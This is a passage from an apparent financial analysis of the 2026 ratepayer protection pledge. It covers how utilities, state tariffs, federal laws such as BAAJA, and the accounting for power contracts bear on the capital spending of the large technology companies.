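The day of the signing was also a poor time to look for a market reaction. Investors had known what the administration wanted since the January plan, and had known about the pledge since Trump's speech to Congress eight days earlier, so little besides the exact wording was new on 4 March. The market's quiet response could therefore mean that the pledge changed nothing or that investors had already taken it into account.

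### Regulated utilities did better than analysts expected

In July 2026, Good (2026) reported for S&P Global that regulated utilities had become the main beneficiaries of data centers' demand for power. Analysts had predicted that independent producers would win most of the supply contracts after Talen sold Amazon a Pennsylvania data center campus powered by the nuclear plant nearby in March 2024. "It's really been the total opposite," said Paul Zimbardo, an analyst at Jefferies, who credited the utilities with being more flexible and innovative than anyone had expected.

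Entergy, a utility in the South, is the best example. It was adding power plants to its rate base to serve data centers, and analysts at Mizuho, Jefferies and CreditSights considered it one of the companies best placed to benefit from AI. Its share price had risen nearly 150% since the beginning of 2024, while that of NiSource, an Indiana-based utility, had risen nearly 100%.

However, the companies that won more contracts didn't necessarily produce the highest returns. Analysts were wrong about who would sign the contracts, but the shares they had favored still rose sharply. The annual gains Kilgore lists imply that Constellation's share price tripled over 2024 and 2025, while Vistra's rose about fourfold and Talen's nearly sixfold. Even after some losses in 2026, early investors in the independent producers probably did at least as well as Entergy's.

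Utilities had the advantage of a strong bargaining position. Salzman's *Tech Giants Are Paying Up to Power AI*, published in late February before the pledge was signed, described how a handful of utilities had gained more bargaining power than technology companies 100 times their size, because those companies were desperate to connect their data centers. The utilities could lock in a decade or more of income. This supports Munster's view that technology companies are willing to pay for power, though it also shows that they were willing before the pledge.

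Independent producers had trouble getting permission to expand. Analysts had expected Talen to sell power from its Montour gas plant in Pennsylvania to a large customer. In February, all three county commissioners voted against the rezoning Talen wanted, citing concerns about electricity bills and the environment.

Protecting households may itself benefit a utility's shareholders. NiSource is building two 1,300-megawatt gas plants and 400 megawatts of batteries to serve Amazon through a separate company, so that Amazon, not residential customers, covers the cost. Andrew DeVries of CreditSights thinks investors pay more for NiSource's shares because of this arrangement. He expects a shakeout among utilities in two to four years, based on "who really protects the ratepayers". If he is right, the pledge could help utilities whose large customers keep it, even if it leads to no additional power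 plants.

Constellation eventually benefited from demand for new power too. On 6 October its shares rose 12% to $300.40, according to Google Finance, after it agreed to increase the output of existing reactors for Google. Morningstar's *Utilities Up After Constellation, Google Deal* (2026) reports that executives compared the added capacity to building a large reactor. Power from such an expansion fits the pledge's call for "additive" supply much better than an old plant's ordinary output. Even so, its shares remained 27% below their high of the previous year.

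### Warnings about prices and overbuilding

By spring, utility shares already reflected much of the good news. Morningstar's *US utilities stocks keep rallying as investors bet on power demand growth* (2026) found that they had gained about 10% in the year to 10 April, while the broader market was roughly flat. The median utility traded 7% above Morningstar's estimate of its fair value, compared with 16% below in October 2023. The analysts Travis Miller and Andrew Bischof still expected earnings to grow, but saw few utilities at attractive prices. They warned that commissions might refuse large rate increases as household bills rose, and preferred utilities that could charge more of the cost to data centers.

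The gains didn't last. By October, the S&P 500's utilities were well down for the year, and they had not recovered by late November, so investors could lose money on power companies even if analysts were right about demand for power. Rising Treasury yields caused much of the decline. Morningstar's *Utilities Up as Treasury Yields Retreat* (2026) describes investors selling utilities for much of 2026 because they could earn more from safer government bonds.

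Doubts about AI especially hurt independent producers. Constellation fell more than 3.5% on 17 November as traders waited for Nvidia's results and the stock-market debut of the AI company Anthropic, according to Morningstar's *Utilities Down on AI Demand Doubts* (2026). Utilities as a whole lost only about 0.3% that month, while the broad market lost about 3%, according to Morningstar's *Utilities Down on Cyclical Bias* (2026). Investors still treated utilities as a refuge, even after two years of valuing them for growth.

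But DeVries pointed out that a utility that grows faster is no longer the same low-risk business. In March, Mizuho said that utility shares rose and fell with what each company said about its long-term growth. In June it warned that this way of valuing them might stop working if companies missed their targets because of construction delays, hostile regulators, equipment shortages or a weaker economy. Some investors were already being careful, with Jefferies reporting more interest in utilities that depended less on data centers, such as Xcel Energy.

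Traditional utility investors are more skeptical, according to DeVries, especially about the industry's growing interest in power generation. He recalled that about 25 years ago, more than a dozen utilities followed the energy trader Enron into the unregulated power business. Many companies went bankrupt, and some handed their plants to creditors. "It was just an absolute disaster," he said. Utilities are now returning to unregulated power. PPL, for example, has formed a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone to build gas plants for data centers. Barclays saw this as an opportunity that PPL's share price didn't yet reflect.

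Energy companies take less risk if they sign a customer before building. NRG, an independent producer that went bankrupt in 2003, had "zero interest" in speculative construction, according to Utility Dive's *The Latest*. Its chief executive, Larry Coben, said it would build only projects that earned at least its announced return of 12% to 15%. The pledge offers similar protection, since its signatories promised to pay for power infrastructure whether or not they use the electricity. But a gas plant can run for 30 years or more, and the contracts proposed for PJM would last 15. If data centers no longer need the power when the contracts end, the plant's owner will have to find another buyer or absorb the loss.

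## Whether the pledge changes what companies would have done

The pledge can raise capital spending only if the companies would have paid less without it. Before they signed, several AI companies had made similar promises, and some states required very large customers to pay for the plants and power lines they needed. A company could therefore keep the pledge in full and spend no more than it had planned.

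### Earlier promises and state rules

Microsoft published its promises in January 2026 in "Building Community-First AI Infrastructure", and OpenAI published its own on 20 January. On 11 February Anthropic, which was not one of the pledge's seven signatories, promised to cover electricity price increases from its data centers. A summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, cites all three as earlier commitments that the pledge matches. *Why the tab for powering data centers will keep rising* (Colman and Behr, 2026) reports that Google also made a promise about costs before Trump's speech to Congress.

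White House pressure may have contributed to some of these promises before the companies signed the pledge. The press had reported in early February that Trump would seek agreements on data centers, and Trump said he had spent six months persuading people that he was serious. But that would not support Munster's argument much, because analysts could read the January and February promises before Munster compared his forecast with theirs.

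State rules are a firmer baseline because a company can't withdraw from them. Without such rules, a data center can easily pay less than the cost of serving it. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) describes utilities competing for technology companies' business and covering the companies' discounts by raising the public's bills. Some utilities now have a large-load tariff, a separate rate for very large customers that often requires a contract of 10 to 15 years. Several of these tariffs make a customer pay for 80% to 85% of the power it planned to use, even if it never opens the data center.

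AEP Ohio was one of the first utilities to adopt such a tariff, after a process that began in May 2024. Once state regulators approved it, the utility's forecast of data center demand fell from roughly 30 gigawatts to around 13. In the Salata Institute's *The data center boom is colliding with the grid's hardest problems* (2026), Ari Peskoe, director of Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, presumes that speculative projects dropped out when they had to sign firm contracts. If so, the tariff cut the forecast by about 17 gigawatts but had little effect on real spending.

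The pledge to pay for power regardless of use adds little where a tariff already makes companies pay for most of the power they reserve. Under an 85% minimum, a company that reserves 1,000 megawatts must pay for 850 of them even if its project fails. The pledge could require it to pay for at most the other 150, and only if it uses less than it reserved.

The pledge adds more in states without such rules, but their number is shrinking. By July 2026, dozens of state legislatures or utility commissions had moved to make data centers pay for their electricity, including new power plants and transmission (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers*). Florida's governor signed a law in May that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs on to households and small businesses.

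### No audit, penalty or definition of full cost

The pledge is legally weak. Perkins Coie describes the main ways of enforcing it as "reputational and political". The firm also points out that the pledge doesn't define "build, bring, or buy", so a signatory might even count power it had agreed to buy before March from a plant under construction. The pledge names nobody to check what the companies pay and has no method for calculating the full cost of serving a data center.

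Peskoe's main objection is that the White House got promises from the wrong people. Data centers are customers, he argues, so a company's promise has no practical effect until a utility proposes the rates and contract terms and regulators approve them.

Rob Gramlich of the consultancy Grid Strategies thinks jurisdictional questions could hamper the pledge, according to RTO Insider's *Questions Raised over Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission governs how utilities divide the cost of the high-voltage grid, while state commissions approve the rates that customers pay. A company that wants to cover its full cost needs both federal and state regulators to determine that cost.

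Utilities also have a financial reason to resist, as Peskoe notes that they often lose their return on a power line if a data center pays for it directly. He knew of only one state, California, that made data centers pay directly for new transmission projects caused by their demand. Elsewhere, the promise to fund all new delivery equipment depends partly on whether utilities agree to it.

Other critics doubted that the companies could protect households even by paying for their own power. Colman and Behr collected several of these objections the day after Trump's speech, before the White House had published the text:

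- Brandon Owens, founder of the advisory platform AIxEnergy, wrote that most of the pressure on costs came from transmission, distribution and preparing the grid, and that these costs remain if a data center generates its own power.
- Travis Kavulla, a former Montana utility regulator who works for a home battery company, expected data centers with their own plants to keep using the grid and to trigger new investment in it.
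- Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, described a "bidding war" for gas turbines, which makes new plants more expensive for everyone.

The published text partly addresses Owens and Kavulla's concern, since the companies promised to pay for delivery upgrades as well as power plants. But it's hard to assign the cost of lines that serve a whole region. PJM had approved $11.8 billion of new transmission projects, with data centers the largest beneficiaries, and was spreading the cost across a region of 67 million people, or about $176 per person before financing costs. The text doesn't resolve Silverman's concern, because a company can pay for its own turbine and still raise turbine prices for later buyers.

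Wholesale markets create the same difficulty. The Regulatory Assistance Project, which works on utility regulation, cites Chicago, where the rate households pay for power supply rose by 3 cents per kilowatt-hour in June 2025, adding roughly $100 to $200 to most households' annual bills. The local utility mainly blamed PJM's capacity auction. A data center that pays its own bill in full does not reverse such an increase. The organization warns against blaming data centers alone, since slow permitting and changes to PJM's rules also raised prices, but it expects the signatories to struggle to keep their guarantee.

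In California, the technology industry opposed legislation to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer at the Utility Reform Network, a consumer advocacy group, told Boak and Daly that the companies opposing these efforts were the same ones signing the pledge. A company might have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, and none of the pledge's five commitments forbids it. Still, the companies' opposition suggests that they expected binding rules to cost them more than the pledge.

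### What the pledge could still change

The pledge gives regulators a public standard. Perkins Coie expects it to serve as a benchmark when commissions divide up costs, even for companies that haven't signed. The Regulatory Assistance Project calls it a "constructive signpost" for negotiations over those costs. If Google proposes a contract that leaves households paying for a substation, a commissioner can ask why the company is breaking its pledge. This could move some costs onto the companies, but only where a regulator or an opponent notices that a proposal falls short of the pledge.

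The July expansion made the pledge somewhat more useful. By 23 July, 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed, including 27 data center developers and 55 utilities, among them NextEra, Duke Energy, American Electric Power and Southern Company. This partly answers Peskoe's objection, because the utilities that write the rates had now made the promise too. By September the pledge had more than 300 signatories, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). But it remained voluntary, and all the governors who signed were Republicans.

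Easier local approval could affect capex more than any of this. Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, argued in September that if Americans believe every new data center will raise their bills, "communities will reject plans, construction will slow and China will gain ground".

There is little sign that the pledge has changed voters' minds. Boak and Daly wrote in July that it had done little to comfort them. New York's governor had ordered a one-year ban on building large data centers, and opposition had spread to rural, Republican parts of Texas. In November, data centers were an issue in races and ballot measures across the country. Residents also object to noise and water use, which a promise about electricity costs doesn't address. Opposition might have been stronger without the pledge, but these events give investors no reason to expect many new approvals.

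### From a voluntary pledge to federal law

Members of Congress tried to turn parts of the pledge into law. A House committee unanimously approved the Ratepayer Protection Act in July, and the full House passed it 417 to 3 on 16 September. The three opponents were progressive Democrats (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*).

The bill would only require each state to consider a standard under which large customers pay the full cost of the new generation and transmission they require. States would have one year to begin considering the standard and two years to finish, and could then reject it. Even if the bill had become law that autumn, states could have taken until late 2028 to decide, too late to explain much spending in 2027.

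The research firm ClearView Energy Partners thought the House ratepayer protection bill would "largely reinforce" a shift already under way as more states adopted large-load tariffs (Howland 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). That seems right, given how many states had acted without the bill. But the data center industry objected to late changes in it (Davidson 2026, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*), so the industry may have expected the bill to influence some undecided states.

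ClearView also correctly doubted that the Senate would pass the bill before the midterm elections. On 17 September Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked an attempt to pass it without a vote because he wanted a law with "real teeth". On 30 September a motion to take it up won 57 of the 60 votes it needed. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) quotes the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, calling the bill "toothless".

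Heinrich and three other senators had a stronger alternative, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). It directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. It also speeds up permits for power plants, transmission lines and other energy projects. The Senate passed it 62–33 on 19 November. Congress had given final approval by 1 December (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*), and it became law that week.

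BAAJA gives a rough idea of what a binding rule could cost the companies. Heinrich's office, citing a Grid Strategies report, said that data centers could contribute about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). That is $35 billion more than under existing policy, or an average of $3.5 billion more a year. Even if the four companies paid all of that extra spending and counted it as capex, it would explain only about 2% of the $170 billion gap between Munster's forecast and the consensus. The estimate leaves out power plants, which cost more, but it covers transmission, the part of the pledge that would be hardest for companies to carry out alone.

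Faster permits may matter more for total spending. *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight* (Lavelle, 2026) reports that opponents of BAAJA feared it would accelerate the data center boom. If they are right, the law could raise capex by letting companies build sooner, regardless of how it affects their share of grid costs.

Congress may already be weakening the requirement to pay. On 3 December the Senate passed a follow-up bill that would exempt data centers that mainly provide internet access, telecommunications or related services. The environmental law group Earthjustice thinks the exemption could extend to cloud services such as Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and to AI services such as ChatGPT, though it says the effect is uncertain. On its broadest reading, many of the data centers that prompted the original law would be exempt. In *Congress Is Fast-Tracking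 A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*, published on a climate blog that opposes the change, Johnson (2026) expects a House vote on 8 December.

It's also unclear how much the March pledge contributed to BAAJA. The House bill drew directly on it, but Heinrich presented his own proposal as a replacement for "voluntary pledges". Voters were angry about electricity bills before an election, so Congress might well have acted without the pledge.

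### AES Indiana's contract with Google

Even under a binding rule, regulators still have to decide what a data center's full cost is. Indiana has had a law on the subject, HEA 1007, since May 2025. The utility AES Indiana used it to draw up a contract for a Google data center in Monrovia. The utility filed the contract in April 2026, seven weeks after Google signed the pledge, and the state commission approved it on 7 October. Because the law predates the pledge, the contract is poor evidence that the pledge changed Google's behavior.

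AES Indiana's *Google pays for what Google needs* describes a contract whose written terms closely match the pledge. The contract lasts at least 15 years and requires Google to pay for all its power and all the new infrastructure it needs. Google must also provide financial guarantees, commit to a minimum level of demand, and cover any remaining costs if it leaves.

AES Indiana projects that its 533,000 existing customers will save about $770 million if Google uses as much power as forecast, because Google will help pay fixed costs that they would otherwise bear alone. At the contract's minimum, Google would contribute only about $300 million, according to New Project Media's *Indiana regulator clears AES Indiana's project to serve Google data center*. Over 15 years, the benefit would be about $38 per customer a year instead of $96.

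The commission found that Google should cover at least 100% of its incremental costs, meaning the costs AES Indiana would not have without Google. *Indiana approves AES plan to power Google data center in Monrovia* (Cassel, 2026) reports a consumer group's concern that other customers could end up paying for $74 million of transmission upgrades, equal to about a tenth of the project's $737 million cost.

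Both sides could be reasoning sensibly. Local equipment is fairly easy to trace to one data center, an expert told Paullin (2026) in *Are data centers really paying their share?*, but upgrades to a regional grid benefit many customers, sometimes in several utilities' territories. Suppose a utility expects to replace an old line for $50 million in 2032, but a data center arrives and the utility instead builds a larger line for $80 million in 2028. The data center's incremental cost could be $30 million, for the extra capacity, or much closer to $80 million, because nobody else needed a new line so soon. The answer depends on what the utility would have built without the data center, which the utility knows far more about than its regulators do.

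A second dispute over Google concerned the $71 million rate increase that the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission approved for AES Indiana in June. Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer group, argued that AES Indiana had downplayed the chance that a large data center would join its system, according to Indiana Public Media's *IURC agrees to reconsider AES Indiana rate case following Google, BlackRock developments* (2026). The group asked to present evidence on how the project would affect customers (Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission, 2026), and the commission agreed in September to reopen the case. If the commission set rates without counting Google's contribution to fixed costs, households could pay too much even though Google covered all its own costs.

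Citizens Action Coalition praised the protections in another Indiana data center settlement, which included the industry's trade group, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana ratepayer advocates hail 'landmark' settlement with data centers, utility company*. But the coalition's *AI Data Center Build-Out Creates Unprecedented Risk to Hoosiers* alleges that utilities are charging other customers for grid work that serves three of the pledge's signatories.

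| Data center | Cost of grid work | Who pays, according to the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Jeffersonville | $216 million | All of Duke Energy's Indiana customers |
| Google, Fort Wayne, and Amazon, New Carlisle | More than $400 million | Customers of the utility I&M |
| Meta, LEAP district | $896 million | Wabash Valley Power Alliance ($627 million), Duke customers ($210 million) and AES Indiana customers ($9 million), among others |

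These figures come from an advocacy group, and the companies may repay some of the money through their own electricity rates. Meta's agreement with Wabash Valley Power Alliance is confidential, so the coalition doesn't know whether Meta will cover the largest amount, $627 million, or the alliance will pass it on to other customers.

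## Whose accounts the power spending appears in

A company can keep the pledge through its electricity bill alone, so Munster's "higher capex for longer" follows from the pledge only if technology companies own the new plants or lease them under terms that count toward their capex totals.

Most of the companies had little experience running their own power plants when they signed the pledge. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, December 2025) reported that every major AI cluster except xAI's ran on grid power, though several companies had started ordering on-site generation.

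### One gigawatt by five routes

Suppose a new data center needs 1 gigawatt of gas-fired capacity, which costs about $2.2 billion to build. The plant opens at the start of year one and lasts 30 years. An outside supplier would want to recover its money over a 15-year contract and earn 8% a year. The example leaves out fuel and maintenance because they cost extra whoever owns the plant.

If the technology company buys the plant, its capex rises by $2.2 billion, and it then deducts about $73 million a year from profit as depreciation. In practice, the company would pay over several years of construction, and depreciation would start only when the plant was ready to run.

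The company could instead hire a supplier to put generators at the data center. The supplier buys the equipment, so the $2.2 billion is its capex, and it needs to charge the company about $257 million a year to earn its 8%. How the company accounts for those payments depends on who controls the equipment. Under US accounting rules, the contract is a lease if it covers particular equipment, the company gets nearly all the benefit from that equipment, and the company decides how to use it, for example when the turbines run. If the supplier makes those decisions, or can freely swap one turbine for another, the company is buying a service and the whole $257 million is an operating cost.

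Renting a turbine for three years when it could run for 30 is normally an operating lease, and the rent is an operating cost. The 15-year contract in the example is a finance lease because it repays the full price of the plant. The customer records a $2.2 billion asset and a matching debt before it has paid anything.

That lease would affect the four companies' capex very differently:

- Microsoft includes new finance leases in its reported capex, so it would add the full $2.2 billion in year one.
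- Meta (2026) includes only "principal payments on finance leases". Of the first $257 million, $176 million is interest, so Meta would add $81 million.
- Alphabet and Amazon would add nothing to the capex figures they forecast. Alphabet (2026), in its filing for June, lists finance lease repayments as a financing cost, separate from its purchases of property and equipment.

A forecast that adds up the four companies' guidance is therefore adding figures that would treat the same power plant in three ways.

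Under a power purchase agreement, the seller owns and finances the plant, which can be far from the data center. If the plant ran 90% of the time, the seller would need about $33 per megawatt-hour to recover the $2.2 billion. The buyer records the cost as the power arrives, so its capex is normally zero. But some of these agreements also count as leases, because the buyer takes all the output of one plant and decides when it runs.

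Under a large-load tariff, the utility builds the plant and adds it to its rate base. If shareholders provide half the money and are allowed to earn 10% on it, and the utility borrows the rest at 5%, it would charge the data center about $238 million before taxes in the first year: $73 million of depreciation, $110 million of profit and $55 million of interest. The technology company treats the whole charge as an electricity cost.

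Under the tariff, if the utility spreads the cost of the plant over 30 years and the data center's contract lasts 15, the utility will still have $1.1 billion to recover when the contract ends. A customer that promised to pay the full cost might have to pay faster, which would raise its annual bill but still not its capex.

A direct payment for grid upgrades is harder to classify because the treatment depends on the contract. These payments usually go toward a substation or power line and would be much smaller than $2.2 billion, but suppose the company paid the utility that much for equipment the utility would own. If the data center can't open without the equipment, the company may be able to count the payment as part of the cost of its own building, which would make it capex. An advance payment for future electricity service is a prepaid operating cost, and a payment the utility will refund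 through lower bills is closer to a deposit.

| Route | Who owns the equipment | Buyer's capex in year one | What appears elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the plant | Technology company | $2.2 billion | Depreciation of $73 million a year |
| On-site supplier, finance lease | Supplier | $2.2 billion, $81 million or nothing, depending on the company | Payments of $257 million a year; $2.2 billion in the supplier's capex |
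| On-site supplier, service contract | Supplier | Nothing | Operating cost of $257 million a year; $2.2 billion in the supplier's capex |
| Power purchase agreement | Power producer | Normally nothing | Operating cost of $257 million a year; $2.2 billion in the producer's capex |
| Large-load tariff | Utility | Nothing | Operating cost of $238 million in year one; $2.2 billion in the utility's capex |
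| Direct payment to the utility | Utility | Between nothing and $2.2 billion | A prepaid cost or deposit, if it isn't capex |

### Why a company might still want to own its plants

Technology companies have a good reason to own plants because they can borrow cheaply. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet sold $20 billion of dollar bonds with an average interest rate of 4.80% and an average maturity of 15 years. If it financed the example plant at that rate and repaid the money over 15 years, it would pay about $209 million a year, $48 million less than the supplier's charge. After that, it would still own a plant that could run for another 15 years. This supports Munster's view, since a company that has to pay for new power anyway may decide that owning it is cheaper.

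On the other hand, the company would have less cash for servers after paying for the plant, and it would bear the risk of construction delays and of owning a plant it no longer needed.

The savings are small compared with what a data center earns. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud business can bring in $10 billion to $12 billion of revenue a year per gigawatt. The supplier's $257 million is 2–3% of that. The companies therefore have little reason to take on owning a plant to save $48 million. They care more about how soon the power arrives. Pandey and colleagues estimate that opening a 400-megawatt data center six months early is worth billions.

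### On-site plants for xAI, OpenAI and Oracle

xAI is the best-known technology company with its own power supply, but it began by renting. It built its first Colossus supercomputer in Memphis using truck-mounted gas turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure and 34 mobile systems with gas engines from another supplier, VoltaGrid. Pandey and colleagues explain that xAI rented the turbines because buying new ones would have meant waiting for the manufacturer.

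By the end of 2025, xAI had more than 500 megawatts of turbines near its data centers. At the cited prices for turbines of this general kind, $1,500 to $2,000 per kilowatt, buying 500 megawatts would have cost $750 million to $1 billion. Solaris had to raise the money for the turbines that xAI rented.

xAI may own more of its later plants. The Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility has an order for 1.9 gigawatts of large turbines to serve xAI, which look more like a permanent power supply than a temporary one. If xAI buys them itself, they will be capex. If a partner buys them and supplies the power, the accounting will again depend on who controls the equipment.

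The largest order for on-site gas generation that Pandey and colleagues had recorded was for a 2.3-gigawatt plant in Texas, which they say OpenAI and Oracle ordered in October 2025. At $2.2 billion per gigawatt, the plant would cost about $5 billion. However, the company that orders power doesn't always buy the generators. That month VoltaGrid announced that it would deploy 2.3 gigawatts of generation for Oracle's data centers, which is probably the same project. VoltaGrid supplies power from equipment it provides, so it most likely owns the plant and has to finance it. Oracle would then have a lease or a service contract, and OpenAI would pay for the power through what it pays Oracle for computing.

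These plants provide little support for Munster's forecast, whoever owns them, because it didn't cover xAI, OpenAI or Oracle. xAI's rented turbines and the Texas order also predate the pledge by months.

A data center can also run on its own generators until the utility connects it, then keep them as backup. A company that expects to need generators as its main supply for only a few years has more reason to rent than to buy. Pandey and colleagues also found that on-site power often costs much more than grid power, which gives companies a reason to switch when they can.

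### Entergy's gas plants for Meta

Meta is one of Munster's four companies, and its data center in northeastern Louisiana needs about as much new generation as the Texas project. Entergy's Louisiana utility is building three gas plants, with a combined capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts, mainly to serve the data center. State regulators approved the plants in August 2025, when Entergy expected them to cost $3.2 billion. Entergy will own the plants, raise the money from its shareholders and lenders, and add the plants to its rate base. Meta signed a 15-year electricity contract.

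None of the $3.2 billion is Meta's capex. If Entergy recovered the cost evenly over 30 years, about $1.6 billion would remain when Meta's first contract ended. Households might have to pay some of that if Meta left and no other large customer replaced it. The pledge is supposed to remove this risk, which Meta could do by agreeing to a longer contract or higher payments. Either would cost Meta money without changing its capex.

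Even the data centers will mostly belong to outside investors. The blog Platformonomics reports that Meta owns 20% of its data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which together should cost $41 billion. Meta has promised to invest $8.2 billion, and outside investors will put up the other $32.8 billion. Meta will rent the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029. Charles Fitzgerald, who writes the blog, wasn't sure whether even Meta's 20% would appear in its reported capex. Since Meta finances its data centers this way, it seems unlikely to insist on owning the power plants.

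### How Alphabet says it gets power

On an Alphabet investor call on 12 November 2026, Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of energy and power, said that the company pays for all the electricity its data centers use and for the direct cost of connecting them to the grid. Alphabet (2026) didn't give a total for its energy spending or say how much of it was capex.

Her description suggests that operating costs make up much of it. Where a regulated utility supplies the power, Google agrees to special electricity rates, including one it calls the Clean Transition Tariff. Where suppliers compete, it brings new generation of its own, either beside the data center or through the wholesale market. Google has cut the negotiation time for power purchase agreements by roughly 80% with a standard contract it helped develop. It would have little reason to put that effort into contracts if it meant to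 own most of its power plants.

Peterson Corio called on-site power "a practical and efficient bridge" where regulations allow it, but said the central grid would be cheaper in the long run. This is close to how Pandey and colleagues describe the industry, and it suggests on-site plants may add less to capex than their publicity implies.

Some of the deals she listed add capacity through other companies' investment. Google has an agreement to support upgrades at Georgia Power's Vogtle and Hatch nuclear plants that will add 96 megawatts. In the PJM region, Google is expanding a deal with the energy company Voltus from 100 megawatts to 1 gigawatt of "virtual power plants", which pay homes and businesses to use less electricity or supply some of their own when the grid is short of power. This can add to the available supply without a new gas plant, and Google's payments to Voltus are for a service.

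Google gained an in-house team that develops power plants when Alphabet bought Intersect, an energy developer, for $5.9 billion in March 2026. The deal added $5.1 billion of property and equipment, but Alphabet's cash-flow statement counts the purchase as an acquisition rather than capex. Plants that Intersect builds from now on would count as capex if Alphabet owns them.

### Purchase commitments and leases

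The companies have promised to spend far more than their capex shows. The newsletter article *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares what they disclosed at the end of September 2026.

| Company | Purchase commitments | Leases that had not begun |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924.4 billion | $130.5 billion |
| Meta | $454.5 billion | $355.7 billion |
| Amazon | $254.4 billion | $164.9 billion |

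Microsoft's quarterly report gave no total for purchase commitments. The other companies' figures aren't directly comparable because the companies count different things. For example, when the price or quantity in a long-term contract can vary, Alphabet uses the maximum, while Meta and Amazon use the minimum.

None of the three companies says how much of its total commitments is for energy. Alphabet's commitments are mainly for chips and other equipment. In June they totaled $811.0 billion, including $707.0 billion for contracts with more than a year to run. Alphabet said the "significant majority" of that $707.0 billion was for long-term supply of equipment and components. The rest of it was for energy and content such as video rights.

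Most of Alphabet's $924.4 billion is for chips. The example plant's fixed payments of $257 million a year add up to $3.9 billion over 15 years, or 0.4% of that total. If Alphabet had signed similar contracts for 20 gigawatts, they would make up about 8% of it.

Alphabet's energy contracts last much longer than its chip orders. Sean reports that they run for three to 26 years, with some obligations lasting until 2054, while Alphabet expects to make most of its payments for equipment by 2031. The energy contracts generally require Alphabet to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it doesn't use it. The pledge calls for the same kind of commitment, which would appear in a footnote years before it appeared as a cost.

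Some energy contracts don't appear in the companies' published figures. Alphabet leaves out power agreements that have no fixed or minimum amount. Meta has clean-energy contracts lasting nine to 25 years with no fixed volume, and doesn't publish a total for them. These figures therefore understate what the companies will probably pay for power, though it is impossible to tell by how much.

Amazon's figures are the most useful for separating power spending from capex. It has promised to buy $159.6 billion of property and equipment, which is future capex, including $63.9 billion in 2027. It reports another $94.8 billion for energy, digital content and software combined, which it buys as part of running its business. Even if the whole $94.8 billion were for energy, investors could not use it to estimate Amazon's 2027 capex.

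Leases could matter more, because some will eventually enter capex totals. A company records a lease as debt only when it gets the use of the building or equipment, not when it signs. BTW Media points out that Meta's lease total isn't money it has already borrowed or spent. The total also adds up payments over as much as 30 years without discounting them, so the assets are worth less than that figure.

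At the end of March, Meta had $182.9 billion of leases that hadn't begun and $237.7 billion of other commitments, according to its note on *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026). By September, both had nearly doubled. *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that the payments due in 2027 under Meta's purchase commitments rose from $81.7 billion to $121.4 billion in three months. Those payments cover cloud computing from other companies, servers and consumer hardware as well as power.

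These leases may be starting to include power plants. In June, Alphabet described $85.2 billion of leases that hadn't begun as "primarily related to data centers". By September the total was $130.5 billion, which Sean describes as mostly for data centers and energy. Meta's description seems to have changed in the same way. In March it listed data centers, shared data center space and network infrastructure, while 金融界 describes the September total as leases for data centers and energy facilities.

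Energy is probably still a small part of Meta's leases. Its lease total rose by $76.7 billion between June and September, and Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* (2026) reports that Meta signed about $68 billion of new data center leases in July. That leaves roughly $9 billion for everything else, or somewhat more if some older leases began and dropped out of the total. Alphabet's increase of $45.3 billion has no such explanation, so energy could be a larger part of it. But leased plants won't count as capex under Alphabet's definition.

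### Guarantees for other companies' equipment

Alphabet also helps power suppliers buy equipment that the suppliers will own. A developer may need to order turbines or transformers years before its plant earns anything, and lenders may not trust the developer to repay them. In return for a future supply of power, Alphabet promises to cover the cost if the developer can't. If Alphabet has to pay, it may get some of the equipment.

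Alphabet's note on *Commitments and Contingencies* puts these guarantees at up to $5.7 billion at the end of 2025 and $7.6 billion by June 2026. They have probably grown much faster since. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) puts Alphabet's guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment at $98.5 billion in September. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reports that $48.0 billion of that covered other companies' data center rent and $27.7 billion was for guarantees Alphabet had promised but not yet signed. If the two articles count the same things, about $23 billion remains for power equipment, three times the June figure.

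The guarantees help new plants get built, as the pledge calls for, and they expose Alphabet to risk. They would add to its capex only if a supplier failed and Alphabet took over the equipment, so an investor looking at capex alone would miss them.

### Utilities' record investment plans

Much of the money for new power appears in utilities' capital spending. Argus Media's *US utilities boost capex plans to records on AI demand* (2026) reports that several of the largest utilities raised their five-year investment plans to record levels in February 2026.

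| Utility | Main area | Five-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| Duke Energy | Carolinas, Florida and Midwest | $103 billion |
| Southern Company | Southeast | $81 billion |
| Dominion Energy | Virginia | $65 billion |
| Oncor | Texas | $47.5 billion |

Together these plans total $296.5 billion, or about $59 billion a year. The annual figure is a little less than a tenth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026. Only part of the utilities' spending is for data centers, since they also have to replace old equipment and serve other customers. Oncor doesn't generate electricity, so its plan is for power lines and related equipment.

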